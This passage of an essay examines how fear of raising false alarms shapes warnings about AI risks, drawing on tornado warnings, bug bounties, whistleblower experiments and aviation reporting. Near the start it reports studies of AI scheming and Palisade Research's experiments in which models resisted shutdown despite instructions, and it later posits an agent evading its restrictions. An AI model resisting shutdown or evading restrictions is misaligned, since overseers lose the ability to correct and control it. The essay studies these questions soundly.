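Charges of hype can also discredit warnings from people who would not profit from them. When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he planned to start or join a nonprofit partly because claims about the urgency of AI's dangers are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". His reasoning suggests that industry researchers lose credibility before anyone knows whether they are right. Academics can face penalties too. The AI researchers surveyed by Caviola and colleagues also expected more criticism for warning of unlikely dangers.

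### Disputes about alarming experiments

Critics can also fault the evidence behind a warning before anyone knows whether the warning was right. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Many of the ape researchers saw what they hoped to see in a few striking episodes. The paper argues that some studies of scheming similarly rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, and describe models' behavior in terms of human motives without enough justification. It does not conclude that scheming is impossible, and it recommends more rigorous experiments.

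Palisade Research, a nonprofit, faced a narrower dispute over its experiments, in which models interfered with being shut down while they worked on mathematics problems. Other researchers attributed the behavior to confusing instructions. Palisade responded with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which reported that several models still sometimes resisted when the instructions plainly told them not to. It also found that the wording and placement of the instructions made a large difference, which partly supports the critics. The behavior could have been real even if the first explanation for it was too simple.

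Criticism of this kind can penalize researchers by damaging their reputations. But the penalty depends on whether the evidence supports the claim, which researchers can control, and not on whether a catastrophe later happens. It should therefore discourage careless warnings more than careful ones. Onlookers may still remember only the accusation that a team overread its results, and researchers who expect that may wait for stronger evidence than the critics would demand.

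### Looking for a penalty for being wrong

A clear example of a penalty for a false alarm would need a warning that proved wrong, harm to the person who gave it, and good evidence that the mistake caused the harm. The table sorts the main cases by these criteria.

| Case | Was the warning right? | What did the warner lose? | What was the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and the 2024 letter | Right about the agreements, unresolved about AI | Kokotajlo risked about $2 million | Refusing to promise not to criticize OpenAI |
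| Aschenbrenner's security memo | Unresolved | His job, after an official warning | Disputed: raising concerns or leaking |
| OpenAI safety executive | Unresolved | Her job | Disputed: opposing a product or discrimination |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Unresolved | Nothing reported | None |
| Coxon | Unresolved | His job | His own choice |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations | Their jobs | Disputed: outspokenness and outside contacts, or mishandling information |
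| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Feared misuse did not appear | Some credibility | Partly being wrong, partly suspected hype |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview | Partly right, partly unresolved | Some credibility | Suspected hype |
| Research on scheming | Unresolved | Some credibility | Disputed methods |

None of the employees in the table clearly suffered for a warning that proved wrong. Only the GPT-2 case comes close, and there the warning came from a company that soon prospered. The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that such penalties are rare, because the cases that would show them are the least likely to become public. The news would not cover an engineer who raises a false alarm about a log, irritates a few colleagues and misses a promotion, or a colleague who watches this happen and decides to keep the next suspicion private.

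A confidential survey could find some of these people. AIWI and Coventry University designed one for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, with questions about what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and had promised a report. It protects respondents by letting them skip any question, including which company they work for, so it has to confirm indirectly that they are real employees, for example by asking questions only an insider could answer. The results will be most useful for measuring the effect of false alarms if they separate employees' fear of being wrong from their fear of being punished for a correct warning.

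## The costs of too many false alarms

False alarms harm listeners as well as warners, because listeners lose time checking them and may stop believing the next warning. A study of American tornadoes links a history of false alarms to more deaths, although survey results are mixed on whether people respond less. The case for penalizing false alarms is strongest in software security, where people who report flaws can often check a suspicion themselves but may not bother if a false report carries no penalty. The case is weaker when the warner can't easily check.

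### Tornadoes after false alarms

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used local differences in this share to test whether false alarms increase casualties. The study compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher.

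The study counts real casualties rather than relying on people's predictions of what they would do, but it doesn't show that the victims had ignored a warning. A region where tornadoes are hard to detect could have more false alarms and more deaths without the false alarms causing the deaths.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is hard to explain if people stop responding because they notice false alarms. People's estimates may differ from the actual ratio partly because nobody tells them when a warning was false, or why.

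In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false alarms among tornado warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. But the average respondent lived in a county where 87 or 88% of warnings had been false, and for about 30% of respondents, every warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys therefore can't show how people would behave if most warnings were correct.

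The casualty study and the surveys also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 60% of people normally take shelter and only the other 40% are at risk. If false alarms reduce sheltering to 55%, the share at risk rises to 45% and deaths rise by 12.5%, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey that relies on people's memory of what they did could easily miss a drop of five percentage points.

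US forecasters have since become more cautious about issuing warnings. Lim and colleagues cite research showing that both false alarms and the share of tornadoes detected in advance have fallen since 2012. A researcher quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that forecasters' skill (d′ in signal detection theory) had not changed but that they now used "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally, which suggests that moving the threshold in either direction would save few lives.

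### Giving the listener a probability

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. A computerized adviser recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. They also gave some participants the probability of freezing.

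*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) describes an experiment with 354 participants that found a moderate cry-wolf effect. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Including the probability in warnings improved compliance and decision quality.

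Caviola and colleagues found that stating a probability protects a warner's reputation when the danger never occurs. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that it also helps the listener, who can see that a 30% chance of ice sometimes justifies salting the road even though ice usually won't form. But LeClerc and Joslyn's participants made the same kind of decision many times and saw each outcome, and few people who receive a warning about an AI model will have had such practice.

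A siren can't indicate how likely a danger is. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. People below a failing dam may not have time to do that, although it would be a sensible response to most warnings.

### Doctors who stop rushing

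Nurses may hesitate to call an emergency team because they fear that needless calls will lead responders to take later ones less seriously, and responders describe this happening. *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* (Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues, 2017) reports on focus groups with 21 doctors and 13 nurses at an Australian hospital where staff made 250 to 400 rapid response calls a month. A junior doctor described being sent away from one call after another and thinking, on the way to the next, "oh I shouldn't rush this". Another said that needless calls left a long list of unfinished work for the next shift.

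Doctors at the hospital can adjust the vital-sign limits that trigger a call for a particular patient. Nurses who were dissatisfied with a doctor's response sometimes kept calling until the doctor either treated the problem or changed the limits. Nurses said that some doctors set the limits at unsafe levels without assessing the patient properly. With unsafe limits, a real deterioration may not trigger a call.

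The focus groups took place at a single hospital. Rihari-Thomas and colleagues did not measure response times, so a doctor who remembers thinking of slowing down may have arrived just as quickly. Still, the accounts show how needless calls could endanger patients by slowing doctors' responses, even if nurses never hesitated to call.

### Bug reports with a price list

Many software companies run *bug-bounty programs*, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. HackerOne, which hosts such programs, publishes how each kind of report affects the reporter's reputation, so one can calculate the warning threshold its rules create.

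According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new member starts with 100 points and gains 7 for a valid report. A bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on its size. The penalty for a mistaken report depends on how the company marks it. The reporter loses nothing for "informative", which usually means that the report was useful but needs no fix. The reporter loses 5 points for "not applicable", the category for reports that don't demonstrate a real security problem, and 10 for spam. The table shows how sure someone who cared only about points would need to be before reporting.

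| How the company marks a mistaken report | Threshold if a valid report earns no bounty | Threshold with the smallest bounty | Threshold with the largest bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Not applicable | 42% | 23% | 8% |
| Spam | 59% | 37% | 15% |

These rules penalize poor reports more than mistaken ones. A careful reporter who turns out to be wrong may still have the report rated "informative", much as a reasonable-belief standard would protect an employee. But the company receiving the report chooses the rating, so a reporter who expects it to be unsympathetic should assume a threshold closer to 42%.

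Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, explain why some penalty is useful. In their model, researchers divide their time between finding possible flaws and checking whether they are real. Only valid reports earn a bounty, and invalid ones carry no penalty. Checking takes time but earns no money, so researchers submit everything they find without checking it, and the company has to do the checking.

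Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies in a numerical example where 20% of the possible flaws are real, a valid report is worth 10 units to the company, and processing any report costs 1 unit. Some researchers in the example are better at checking than others.

| Remedy | Gain to the company |
|---|---|
| Limit how many reports each researcher can send | 13% |
| Accept reports only from researchers who are right often enough | 31% |
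| Deduct money for each invalid report | 52% |

Of the three remedies in *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags, 2017), the deduction, which the paper calls a "validation reward", does best because each researcher can decide how much checking is worthwhile. The percentages depend on the invented values, and all three remedies can drive researchers away if bounties are too low. The paper treats wasted effort as a further problem for bug-bounty programs.

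In this example, even an unchecked report is worth having. It has a 20% chance of being worth 10 units, or 2 on average, and processing it uses up 1. The company gains from the penalty because researchers check their findings, and it would lose if they stayed silent instead. A penalty is therefore most useful when the person giving the warning can check it more easily than the person receiving it. The engineer can find out fairly easily whether the old script switches accounts after a failed login, so a small penalty for not checking would do little harm. It may be hard for anyone to establish what the agent was aiming at, and a penalty for being wrong about that would mostly keep people silent.

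### Newcomers with one good report

HackerOne also lets companies filter reporters by their record. Companies can set a minimum Signal, which HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines as a person's average reputation points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. The long-standing default minimum is 0, and *Signal Requirements* recommends 1 for new programs and those that want fewer reports.

If a company marks every mistaken report "not applicable", a reporter has to be right 42% of the time to keep a Signal of 0, and 50% of the time to keep a Signal of 1. Someone who honestly reports possible flaws that each have a 10% chance of being real would average −3.8. If the company marked those mistaken reports "informative" instead, the same person would average 0.7, which meets the default minimum of 0 but not the stricter minimum of 1.

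Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's figures, in which the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to around 25% after the company introduced such filters and limits on the number of reports. This drop doesn't show how many valid reports the rules discouraged. Out of 1,000 reports before the change, 460 would have been valid. The invalid share would fall to about 25% if all 460 still arrived with 153 invalid ones, but also if only 230 valid reports arrived with 77 invalid ones.

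Newcomers have no record, so HackerOne gives three trial reports to people who don't meet a company's minimum. A single accepted report restores all three. Someone who uses up all three without having one accepted must wait 90 days, unless one of those reports is accepted in the meantime. A newcomer with one well-supported finding should have no trouble, but one who reports three separate suspicions, each with a 10% chance of being right, has a 73% chance of being wrong on all three and having to wait.

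Some projects are stricter. Node.js, which maintains software for running web applications, received more than 30 reports in a month over the 2025 holidays, more than its security team could handle. It began requiring a Signal of 1. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that researchers without a record have been unable to report through HackerOne since February 19. They have to contact the project's security staff through a chat service instead. Someone who finds one serious flaw by chance has little reason to build a record elsewhere first, as a professional can.

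An engineer who finds one alarming log in an entire career is in the same position. A safety team that ranked reports by the sender's track record would put the engineer's report near the bottom, however good the evidence. Ranking reports by the evidence attached to them would avoid this.

### The flood at curl

The curl project, which maintains widely used free software for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of flaws because it received so many false ones. During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, hoping to collect a bounty. In a talk covered by LWN, project leader Daniel Stenberg described several attempts to stop these reports. Asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans did not work well because a banned person could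 open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough to stop the false reports.

As cheap-talk theory would predict, the maintainers learned little from reports that were free to submit and came from people hoping for easy money. The project had no effective penalty for bad reports, so it removed the reward at the end of January 2026. By late February, the reports had mostly stopped, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), though the project had changed reporting platforms at the same time, which may have contributed. Removing the reward discourages people who report for money, including honest professionals, but it doesn't punish anyone for an honest mistake.

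Curl's maintainers were overloaded again after the project went back to HackerOne in March, even though false reports did not return. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the harder problem was the high volume of accurate ones. About ten new reports arrived each day during one week in October, according to his weekly update of October 24, 2026. On November 5, an automated scanning service run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email and rated 44 of them low in severity (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The curl project had signed up for the scan, but its maintainers still had to sort through the results.

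A penalty for false alarms would do little about reports that are mostly correct. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that people should post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Public reporting would not reduce the work per report, and it would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but the main maintainers were close to their limit.

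The maintainers continued to believe the reports. Many reports now include a *reproducer*, a piece of code that triggers the problem, so a maintainer can test the claim without trusting the person who sent it.

### Lost time and lost belief

The time needed to check warnings depends on how many there are and how hard each is to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspicious cases, staff who used society's threshold gave 227 warnings, 84 of them about real dangers. If each warning takes four hours to check, one person needs about 900 hours, or half a year, to check them all. If each takes a week, the company needs about five people working all year. That may still be a good use of money, and the company could reduce the work through *triage*, a quick first look to decide which reports deserve a full inquiry. As curl's experience shows, triage can fail when the number of reports grows faster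 than the number of people available to read them.

Triage helps less when false alarms have made people stop believing reports, because someone must still take each report seriously enough to look. The damage is likely to be greatest when listeners must act before they can check, when acting is burdensome, and when nobody explains afterwards why the alarm was false. Tornado warnings and sirens meet most of these conditions. Even when people can check a report, they can become less likely to do so, as the prosecutors did in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment on whistleblower protection.

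In the same example, staff with a penalty ratio of 1 reported only 46 of the 100 dangers but raised just 16 false alarms. Suppose listeners investigate all of those warnings, but grow tired of the 227 warnings that staff give under society's lower threshold and ignore some of them at random. The lower threshold still uncovers more dangers as long as listeners investigate at least 55% of the warnings. If finding a danger matters nine times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the lower threshold is better overall as long as they investigate at least 65%. The company can therefore tolerate a moderate loss of belief in warnings, but if listeners ignored half of them, it would do better with the higher threshold.

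A confidential internal report should usually carry less of this risk than a public warning. A few people can examine the evidence before anyone delays a release or alarms the public, so if the engineer's suspicion proves wrong, the public has no false alarm to remember. The reviewers also learn the result, so they can judge whether a mistaken report was careless.

The risk remains because the same few people receive every report. A safety team that has found nothing in its last 30 inquiries may be as reluctant to start another as the junior doctor was to climb another flight of stairs. The team may also be able to raise its threshold for investigating without telling anyone, as some doctors did by changing a patient's alarm limits. Staff would then keep sending reports that the team no longer investigated. An employee who discovers this may warn the public instead, and a false alarm does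 more damage when it is public.

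## Trials of ways to make mistaken warnings safe

Employers and regulators have tried to encourage warnings by promising people job security, praise, immunity or anonymity. These promises often produce more reports, but few trials have checked whether the extra reports reveal more real dangers. In one laboratory experiment, protection attracted so many false claims that prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and misbehavior was no more likely to come to light. The best-known successes are in aviation, where immunity mainly protects people who report their own errors. These successes are therefore only indirect evidence about the fear of raising a false alarm.

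### Protecting anyone who reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues published their experiment on whistleblower protection in 2020, and their 2018 working paper gives the details. The participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving, at the expense of a powerless third party. An employee chose whether to report the employer to a prosecutor, deciding separately for the case where the employer misbehaved and the case where the employer did not. The prosecutor then decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer was fined 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

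Half of the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them, so employers wanted to dismiss them whatever they did. When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and 1% of the productive employees who stayed silent.

The table compares three rules. The first gave employees no protection. The second protected them from dismissal if they made any report, and the third only if an investigation confirmed the misbehavior they reported. A false claim is a report about an employer who had done nothing wrong.

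| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported misbehavior | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported misbehavior | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who made a false claim | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who made a false claim | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

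Protecting everyone who reported brought out more true reports, but false ones rose even more. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating real misbehavior and lost 20 by investigating an innocent employer. By the formula for the warning threshold, investigating was worthwhile only if a report had at least a 67% chance of being true. Without protection, 71% of reports were true. With protection for any report, only 58% were, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored them all.

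Many prosecutors investigated anyway, especially those who gave more away in a separate money-sharing game. Under this rule, prosecutors investigated 73% of reports in the first ten rounds but 57% in the last ten, while the rate of false claims by unproductive employees rose from 77% to 90%.

Together, these rates give a rough estimate of the share of misbehavior that prosecutors investigated, with or without a report. If the two kinds of employee were equally common among misbehaving employers, the share was about 71% without protection, 62% with protection for any report, and 70% with protection only for confirmed reports. The extra reports therefore did not uncover more misbehavior. The published paper also found no improvement in detection or deterrence, mainly because prosecutors were less inclined to investigate.

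Employees knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so these false claims were deliberate. Most came from people trying to keep a job they would otherwise lose. Some productive employees also made false claims every time they could. They were more averse to risk than those who never did, which suggests they wanted insurance against dismissal.

The difference matters most for the third rule, which looks best in the table. Because that rule protects only confirmed reports, an engineer who honestly believes there is a 5% chance that an agent was evading its restrictions would go unprotected 19 times in 20. This brings back the penalty for false alarms for people who are unsure. The rule also left some truthful employees unprotected in a further version of the experiment, where investigations missed 30% of misbehavior. The share who reported misbehavior fell slightly, from 92% to 86% among unproductive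 employees and from 80% to 76% among productive ones, but these drops could be due to chance.

The researchers meant the second rule to resemble the reasonable-belief standard, but they assumed that every report met it, so the experiment shows what happens when such a standard screens out nobody. A real engineer would have to produce the log, which someone inventing a concern could not do.

### Praising inquiries that find nothing

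An employer can reward people for reasonable suspicions that prove wrong, as well as protect them. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* describes three experiments in which Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tried such rewards with auditors.

In the first, 112 practicing auditors read that they had looked into a client's figures for depreciation and found nothing wrong. The inquiry had gone over budget and annoyed the client. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", and the other half read that the rating was "met expectations". Next, they all examined the sales of a sporting goods business. Sales had supposedly grown by 9%, although other measures of the company's size, such as its number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

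The auditors who had received the reward were less likely to act on the warning signs. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, shows that the difference was concentrated among auditors who saw the 41% drop. At that level, 70% of the unrewarded auditors wanted more work done, compared with 44% of the rewarded ones. Across all three levels, the two groups asked for more work about equally often. Each group had only about 18 auditors at each level, so chance could explain some of the gap.

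The rewarded auditors had noticed the problem, since they also rated the inconsistency as larger when the drop was larger. The researchers think these auditors saw the reward as luck and chose not to risk another inquiry, because it would probably find nothing and they did not expect a manager to praise them for that twice. In line with this explanation, rewarded auditors predicted that the manager would rate their next piece of work lower than they rated it themselves.

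The second experiment gave the same kind of reward to 36 practicing auditors and 52 graduate students of accounting. The auditors again became less likely to follow up, but the students became more likely to. The reward didn't surprise the students, and the researchers concluded that working in audit firms teaches people to expect no credit for an inquiry that finds nothing. Students differ from auditors in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that work experience is the reason.

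In the third experiment, half of a group of 71 accounting students learned that their supervisor consistently supported reasonable inquiries, whatever the inquiries found. These students were better at identifying the warning signs and more likely to investigate them. A company that wants its engineers to report weak suspicions should therefore probably treat every reasonable report the same way, rather than give one surprise award for a false alarm.

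The third experiment involved only students, so it didn't show whether consistent support can change the habits of people who have already learned to hold back. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) tested this with practicing auditors who used software to flag suspicious figures. Consistent rewards made them more skeptical, but not when the software gave more false alarms. People most need a supervisor's support when most of their suspicions prove wrong, but it may be least effective then.

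The working paper includes a survey of 127 auditors, most of whom had evaluated subordinates. They gave a subordinate's reasonable but fruitless inquiry a higher rating if they expected their own superior to reward them for it. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on a release date may find it hard to praise an engineer's false alarm that delays the release.

### Immunity for near-collisions

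A pilot who reports a near midair collision may be admitting to breaking a rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects such reports and also punishes violations, and before 1968 it learned that many incidents went unreported because people feared punishment. It therefore promised not to penalize anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), a circular to pilots, extended this promise to the end of 1971.

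While the immunity lasted, the FAA recorded an average of 1,620 near misses a year. In 1972, after it expired, the number fell to 231 (McKenzie and Shughart, 1987, *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*). Actual near misses can hardly have fallen sevenfold in a year, so most of the drop must reflect changes in how often people reported them or the FAA recorded them.

Records can be unreliable even when pilots report. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains that the FAA raised its count of near misses for 1984 from 299 to 589 after finding that it had left many reports out of its database. Some had never reached its headquarters. Still, omissions on that scale would explain only part of an 86% drop.

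It is harder to tell whether the immunity helped the FAA find more dangers. Near-miss reports are subjective, and in the 1980s the FAA accepted any event that a pilot believed was a near miss, however far apart the aircraft were. The FAA also noted that the number of near-miss reports did not correlate statistically with the number of collisions. But collisions are rare (there were 24 in 1985), and the purpose of the reports is to prevent them, so the lack of correlation is only weak evidence that the reports were useless.

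The immunity also addressed a different fear from the engineer's. A pilot who reports a near miss usually worries that a correct report will lead to punishment, not that the report is mistaken. In the payoff model, immunity from such punishment works like an end to retaliation, which raises the gain from being right. The large response suggests that this kind of fear can silence most people who have something to report.

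### A listener who cannot punish

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had earlier narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear about it, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

The FAA set up a general program for reporting safety problems in 1975, but most aviation organizations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that they did not trust the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near-collisions. In 1976, the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The designers of the new Aviation Safety Reporting System expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

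The FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in an incident if someone reported it within days. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. NASA analysts could telephone the person who sent a report, and then removed everything that might identify the reporter, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours. To win over pilots' organizations, the FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

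There is some direct evidence that these reports revealed dangers. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins. Bulletins in 1979 led an airport to resurface a runway that was slippery in the rain and prompted corrections to outdated charts.

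The FAA's regional directors unanimously said that the system had provided no significant information they did not already have. Both sides had an interest in whether the system was judged useful, since the FAA wanted to punish more violations and pilots wanted to keep their immunity. The resurfaced runway is better evidence than either side's opinion, because the report seems to have got it fixed, even if an official already knew that it was slippery.

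Immunity did make it harder to enforce the rules. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and said that immunity had prevented another 116, or about a quarter of the total. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. These pilots had a selfish reason to report, like the employees in the Hamburg experiment, but their reports could still be true and useful.

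In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity. After protests from pilots, air traffic controllers and Congress, he accepted a compromise. Only the person who files a report is now protected. The FAA won't fine that person or suspend their license, but it may still record a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the person must file within ten days and must have had no violation in the previous five years.

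The system has grown despite the narrower immunity, and now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. This shows that a reporting system can thrive without complete immunity, though the cut may still have discouraged some reports, since air traffic and much else have also changed since 1979. Confidentiality may matter more than immunity, and a federal regulation still forbids the FAA to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

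InvestigateWest quoted Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting program, as saying that the number of reports kept breaking records although funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts were reading every report within three days.

The system also handles a different kind of message from most warnings about AI. In a presentation, NASA (2017) described it as a way to detect "weak" signals and generate hypotheses, and said that it was not a whistleblowing system. A mistaken report takes some of an analyst's time but doesn't ground an aircraft. An AI company could set up a similar system for odd logs that don't yet justify delaying a release. The reports would have to go to someone with no say over the career of the engineer who sent them.

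The company would not be able to tell from an increase in reports whether its AI systems were becoming more dangerous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a non-punitive reporting program for charter flights, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) says the program's data can show where risk is concentrated, but not yet how much the risk has changed.

### Denmark's compulsory reports

Denmark passed a law in 2001 that required pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents. The law also protected them from punishment for what they reported, kept their reports confidential, and made it an offense to break that confidentiality. Reports to Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system.

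The increase is too large to have come from a change in the number of incidents. But the law introduced a duty to report at the same time as it removed punishment, so the figures don't show which mattered more. In the payoff model, both changes encourage reporting, because removing punishment makes a report less harmful to the person who sends it and a duty to report makes silence riskier.

The count also doesn't measure how many more dangers Naviair found. Controllers who used to report only the most serious incidents probably began to report many minor ones. If all 15 of the earlier reports concerned serious incidents and only one in twenty of the new ones did, the number of serious incidents reported would have tripled to 45. If only one in sixty of the new ones did, the number would have stayed at 15.

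### Landings that pilots should abandon

Many airlines promise not to blame pilots for a *go-around*, breaking off a landing and circling back to try again. Airline rules generally require one if the approach is unstable, for instance if the aircraft is too high or too fast near the runway. But the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation accidents, found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches.

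The decision to go around resembles a warning about an unlikely danger. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so most go-arounds are unnecessary, though no one can tell which ones. Each one burns fuel and delays passengers, but it can also prevent an accident.

Flight recorders show which approaches were unstable whether or not the pilots say anything, so researchers can measure this kind of silence unusually well. Pilots might abandon even fewer landings without no-fault policies, so the low figure doesn't prove that the policies are useless. To find out, researchers would have to compare airlines before and after they adopted such a policy, or airlines with and without one.

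It does suggest that a promise of no blame is far from enough. Pilots may be confident they can correct the approach, or may think the go-around is risky too. They have also seen many unstable approaches end well. An engineer who has looked at 50 alarming logs and found a bug behind each one could become just as relaxed about the next, even at a company that never punishes false alarms.

### Non-punitive reporting in hospitals

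Hospitals have borrowed heavily from aviation, but their programs usually change several things at once. In a controlled trial in Australia, Evans and colleagues (2007) gave some hospital units training, several ways to report an incident, better handling of reports and more feedback. Staff in these units then reported more incidents than staff in similar units without these changes. The trial shows that hospitals can increase reporting, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from reducing the fear of blame.

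More reports can also mean that staff are reporting more trivial events. A hospital could check this with the record reviews that revealed how little harm staff report. Suppose reviewers find 100 harmful events in the records from before a non-punitive policy and another 100 from after it began, and staff had reported 14 of the first 100. If staff report 40 of the second 100, the policy has revealed dangers that the hospital would have missed. If the total number of reports triples but staff still report only 14 of the harmful events, the policy has mostly added paperwork. Studies that compare only the number of reports before and after a policy can't be used to distinguish these results.

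### Hiding who spoke

Caviola and colleagues found that anonymity makes people more willing to warn of unlikely disasters. Its main weakness is that it protects a person only if someone else could plausibly have made the report. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a formal promise of anonymity may do little in practice, because often only a few people know about the misbehavior. If 20 engineers have read the log behind an unsigned report, a manager who guesses at random has a 5% chance of naming the one who wrote it, but if only one engineer has read the log, the manager can tell who wrote the report.

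Anonymity also makes it harder to ask reporters questions. In the late 1970s, NASA's analysts wanted to call back the senders of about 16% of reports and reached about 70% of those they tried, so they clarified about 11% of all reports. They could not have done this if the reports had been anonymous. An investigator would probably have questions about a much larger share of suspicious AI logs, because what a log means can depend on what a colleague told the agent to do.

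NASA kept the sender's name for a few days and then removed it. This gives the sender most of the protection of anonymity, but only if they trust the people who hold the name in the meantime. The earlier FAA program shows how hard it can be to get reports without that trust.

### Asking everyone

An organization can regularly ask all of its staff to list their concerns instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Because everyone has to answer, answering does not mark a person as a troublemaker. An engineer who knows about a suspicious log but writes "no concerns" has also made a false statement that someone could later find, rather than simply staying silent.

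In an earlier example, an engineer's warning threshold was 50% when a miss had a one-in-four chance of being discovered, but 25% when discovery was certain. A signed form could cause that drop without any change in the penalty for a false alarm.

Aviation again provides the closest evidence. NASA interviewed about 25,000 pilots and promised them anonymity, according to an Associated Press story summarized by SmarterTravel. The interviews indicated that near-collisions and runway interference were far more common than anyone had recognized from voluntary reports to the FAA. Asking people directly therefore seems to bring out events they would not report on their own.

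The comparison doesn't show whether the direct question or the promise of anonymity made the difference, because the pilots received both. They were also relying on memory, and the crews of two aircraft could both describe the same near-collision. Interviews like these can estimate how common a problem is, but an anonymous answer about an event months ago may be too vague to help anyone fix the cause.

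The main weakness of routine prompts is that people get used to them. A team of 20 people who each fill in a weekly form produces about 1,000 forms a year. Most will say "none", and whoever reads them may start to skim. Some staff will write "none" without thinking, while others will list every conceivable worry so that nobody can accuse them of missing something. Asking for a probability and a reason with each concern would make both habits easier to spot, but it would also make the form longer.

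### Holding a report until another matches it

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to remove the risk of speaking first. A person gives a report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until someone else reports the same person or problem, and then releases both reports. The idea fits sexual harassment well, since one offender may have several victims who don't know about each other. The nonprofit Callisto has built such a system for reports of sexual assault.

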